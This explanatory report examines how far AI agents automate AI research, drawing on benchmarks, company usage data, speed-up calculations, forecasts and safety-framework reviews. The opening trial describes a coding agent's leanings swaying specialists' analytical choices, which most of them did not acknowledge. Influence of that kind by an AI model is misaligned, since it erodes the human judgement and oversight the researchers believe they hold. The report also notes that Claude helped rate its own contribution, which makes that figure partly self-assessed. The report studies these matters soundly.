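Agents can still influence decisions during work that would be labelled as analysis in a usage log. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared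 with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they later justified their choices.

The trial suggests that a researcher can keep formal control of a project while the agent decides much of how the work is done. It doesn't show that experts follow bad advice, because both options were designed to be reasonable.

### Success on delegated tasks

In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

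Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Writing such code is part of implementation, the stage where agents score above 90 on PaperBench Code-Dev. The results may differ because serving code has to work inside a large existing system, whereas a PaperBench agent writes its code from scratch. Whatever the reason, a high benchmark score on one kind of coding does not reliably predict performance on another.

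These percentages cover only tasks that people chose to delegate, not the work that researchers kept because they expected an agent to fail at it or because explaining it would have taken too long. A person had also decided that each task was worth doing and described it to the agent, so the usage data, like the benchmarks, doesn't show how well agents choose and define tasks themselves. In its September analysis, OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine, which probably removed many of the vaguest ones.

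The success rate can also change when researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. In a hypothetical example, agents complete 50% of the tasks that suit them and 5% of the others. If 40% of the delegated tasks are suitable, the success rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. If researchers learn what to delegate and the suitable share rises to 91%, the success rate rises to about 46%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents.

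But a change in habits seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before, which would tend to lower the success rate. So agents have probably improved, though these figures don't show by how much.

In OpenAI's earlier data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

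### ARE-bench: requests from real research sessions

*ARE-bench* (Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on 75 requests that researchers made in their own sessions with AI agents, such as to repair a script or add a table to a paper. The agent gets the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project folder as it was when the researcher made the request, including outdated versions and failed attempts. An LLM judge grades the work against a hidden checklist with an average of 15.6 items, and the agent succeeds only if it passes every item.

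GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest success rate of the seven models, at 66.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 56.9%, and the others stayed below 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 92.7% of the checklist items on average, and in 47 of its 76 failed runs it missed only one or two.

A result that misses a few items can still be useless for research. In one task, the agent has to repair the training code for a model called CylindFormer. Two runs got training working again, but one of them passed only 16 of the 20 items because it changed parts of the method described in the project's reference paper. A researcher who didn't notice would have trained a different model from the one in the paper. Both repairs would have passed a test that checked only whether the code ran.

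Lin and colleagues also scored runs on a shorter checklist that left out requirements from earlier instructions and existing files. On this checklist, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each succeeded in about 69% of runs. With those requirements included, they succeeded in 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Some decline was inevitable, because more checks give an agent more chances to fail. But the gap between DeepSeek and Kimi also grew from less than half a percentage point to 11.6 points, so the shorter checklist had missed a real difference between them.

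Experiment design and execution were among the three hardest stages for every model. Averaged over the models, agents met all the requirements in 59.5% of cases for design and 57.4% for execution, compared with 71.3% for code. Longer checklists don't seem to explain the gap, since tasks with each type of requirement averaged 6.8 items for code, 6.5 for design and 5.2 for execution. Agents therefore still have trouble both choosing research and carrying it out, at least in the middle of someone else's project.

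Like most benchmarks, ARE-bench supplies the research question, because each task begins with a researcher's request. Its designers also kept only requests whose outcome they could check.

### How much faster could research go?

Benchmarks hardly test whether agents can choose good questions, so some people doubt that high scores mean research will soon speed up greatly. Others reply that running experiments is most of the work, so automating that alone would change the pace of research.

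A simple calculation with invented numbers can support both sides. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 30 days choosing and framing the question and 70 days carrying out the research. If agents carry out the research ten times faster, the project takes 30 + 70/10 = 37 days, making it about 2.7 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the other 30 days would limit the speed-up to about 3.3 times.

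| Share of time spent carrying out research | Speed-up if that part goes ten times faster | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 |

A 2.7-fold speed-up would be enormous by historical standards, but it is far below tenfold. People would spend 30 of the shortened project's 37 days (81%) choosing and framing the question. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks in its own work.

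The calculation assumes that the parts happen one after another and that faster agents shorten the whole second part. But some of the 70 days are spent waiting for training runs, which an agent can't shorten just by writing code faster. OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress.

Estimates of the overall effect differ widely for this reason. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research puts that requirement at about 40-fold faster labour, disputes it, and guesses that fivefold would be enough. In the simple calculation, a fivefold speed-up doubles the total if labour accounts for 62.5% of the time, while a 40-fold speed-up is needed if labour accounts for 51.3%. A modest disagreement about labour's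 share of the time can therefore produce an eightfold disagreement about the speed-up that agents need to provide.

### Can cheap experiments replace careful choice?

If experiments become cheap enough, agents may not need good judgement, because they can try many ideas and keep those that work. For example, if 20% of a good researcher's ideas work and only 5% of an agent's do, the agent can find as many successful ones by testing four times as many ideas.

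It will also collect more false successes. Suppose every idea that works passes its test, but so do 5% of the ideas that don't.

| | Ideas tested | Real successes | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Agent | 400 | 20 | 19 |

Nearly half of the agent's apparent successes would be false, compared with a sixth of the researcher's. Someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out which results are real. Running many experiments is therefore a poor substitute for judgement when results vary by chance, as they did in InnovationEval.

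Agents searching in parallel may also make the same choices, and a thousand agents that all test the same obvious idea learn little more than one would. In *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) warns that such agents tend to duplicate each other's projects, although his earlier work found that a short set of instructions can reduce this. The instructions make the agents choose more carefully, so even a very large search needs some of the judgement it is supposed to replace.

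Some evidence suggests that AI assistance already speeds up progress while people make the main decisions. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated rate of improvement fell to 1.4 times the historical rate when METR included other companies' models.

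This supports the view that agents can make a large difference without choosing the questions. But the evidence comes from clearly defined tasks, which are the ones agents do best and developers can most easily train for. Progress on research with vaguer goals could be much slower, and this measure wouldn't show it. METR also didn't run a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

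The human advantage in choosing ideas may also be temporary. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage.

### Forecasts that begin with RE-Bench

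Forecasters have to estimate how long it will take AI to learn what the benchmarks leave out. One forecasting method behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, is called "benchmarks and gaps". The forecasters first extrapolate RE-Bench scores to predict when agents will match the best human experts on the benchmark's tasks. They then list the differences between those tasks and real engineering work at an AI company, estimate how long developers will need to overcome each one, and add up the times.

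Epoch AI illustrates the size of these gaps by contrasting fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and without a clear criterion for success.

A forecast of this kind, with invented numbers, might start with agents mastering RE-Bench in January 2026. The forecaster then adds ten months for them to learn to handle longer tasks, five for larger codebases, six for working without a ready-made score and three for managing several projects. The total of 24 months gives a date of January 2028. If AI assistance doubles the pace of development throughout, the 24 months become 12, and the date moves to January 2027.

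RE-Bench determines only the starting point of such a forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 already reaches METR's pass marks in 97% of runs, so the forecast now depends almost entirely on the estimated gaps, for which there is far less data. TasteVal's hidden-metric tasks offer some evidence about working without a ready-made score, but there are only four of them.

The forecast's endpoint is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research much faster than the best engineers. That definition also leaves out deciding which research to pursue, which the forecasters expect AI to take longer to learn.

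The AI 2027 forecasters also extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the team calling this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Extending this trend is simpler than estimating each gap, but it relies on the unstated assumption that agents will improve at untested work at a similar pace. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar assumption in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* when he takes METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

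### How safety frameworks use the scores

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will respond if their models reach dangerous levels of capability. One capability they watch for is the ability to automate AI research. Research benchmarks are most useful here when low scores rule out that danger, as Google DeepMind argues about RE-Bench.

This reasoning no longer works once models score highly, so a company then needs other evidence that its models can't automate research. According to a review by METR (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used its model. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

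In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August had described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one indicator.

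None of the sixteen benchmark suites in the table could have settled this argument, because it was about how fast a whole company's research was moving. An agent's score on a task is only indirect evidence of that speed.

### Tracking automation without benchmarks

Several groups have therefore proposed measuring automation inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests 14 measures, including benchmarks. They think benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but might not show how far away it is. The table lists five of their other measures. The last column is an interpretation.

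| Measure | What it could show | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Whether people move from coding to planning and checking | Staff may object to time-tracking software |
| Surveys about AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI influences research priorities | People may not notice or report its influence |
| Lists of actions that agents may take without approval | How much authority agents have | Agents may rarely use a permission |
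| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing labour with computing | The share also rises when companies train larger models |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human checking | Whether people catch agents' mistakes | Some defects stay undiscovered |

The survey comes closest to measuring problem selection, but its answers may be unreliable. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, only 15% of experts mentioned the agent when explaining choices it had influenced, and managers might also understate an agent's part in setting priorities. Randomly varying which option an agent favours, as that trial did, would give better evidence than asking people afterwards.

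Epoch AI proposes tracking the share of research tasks that AI has automated, surveying how much AI helps with each task, and analyzing usage logs. Anthropic already publishes a figure similar to the first. By its estimate, the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude led was below 1% in February and had reached 26% six months later. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, much like level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

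Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, so choosing a research question would count for very little, and the share could approach 100% even if people still chose every question. Claude also provided some of the ratings behind the figure, so the figure is partly Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

OpenAI thinks companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Some of the data would be commercially sensitive, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments also set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful in the dispute about judgement. They would replace the invented 70% in the speed-up calculation with a measured figure, and show whether people spend a larger share of their time choosing questions as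 agents take over the rest.
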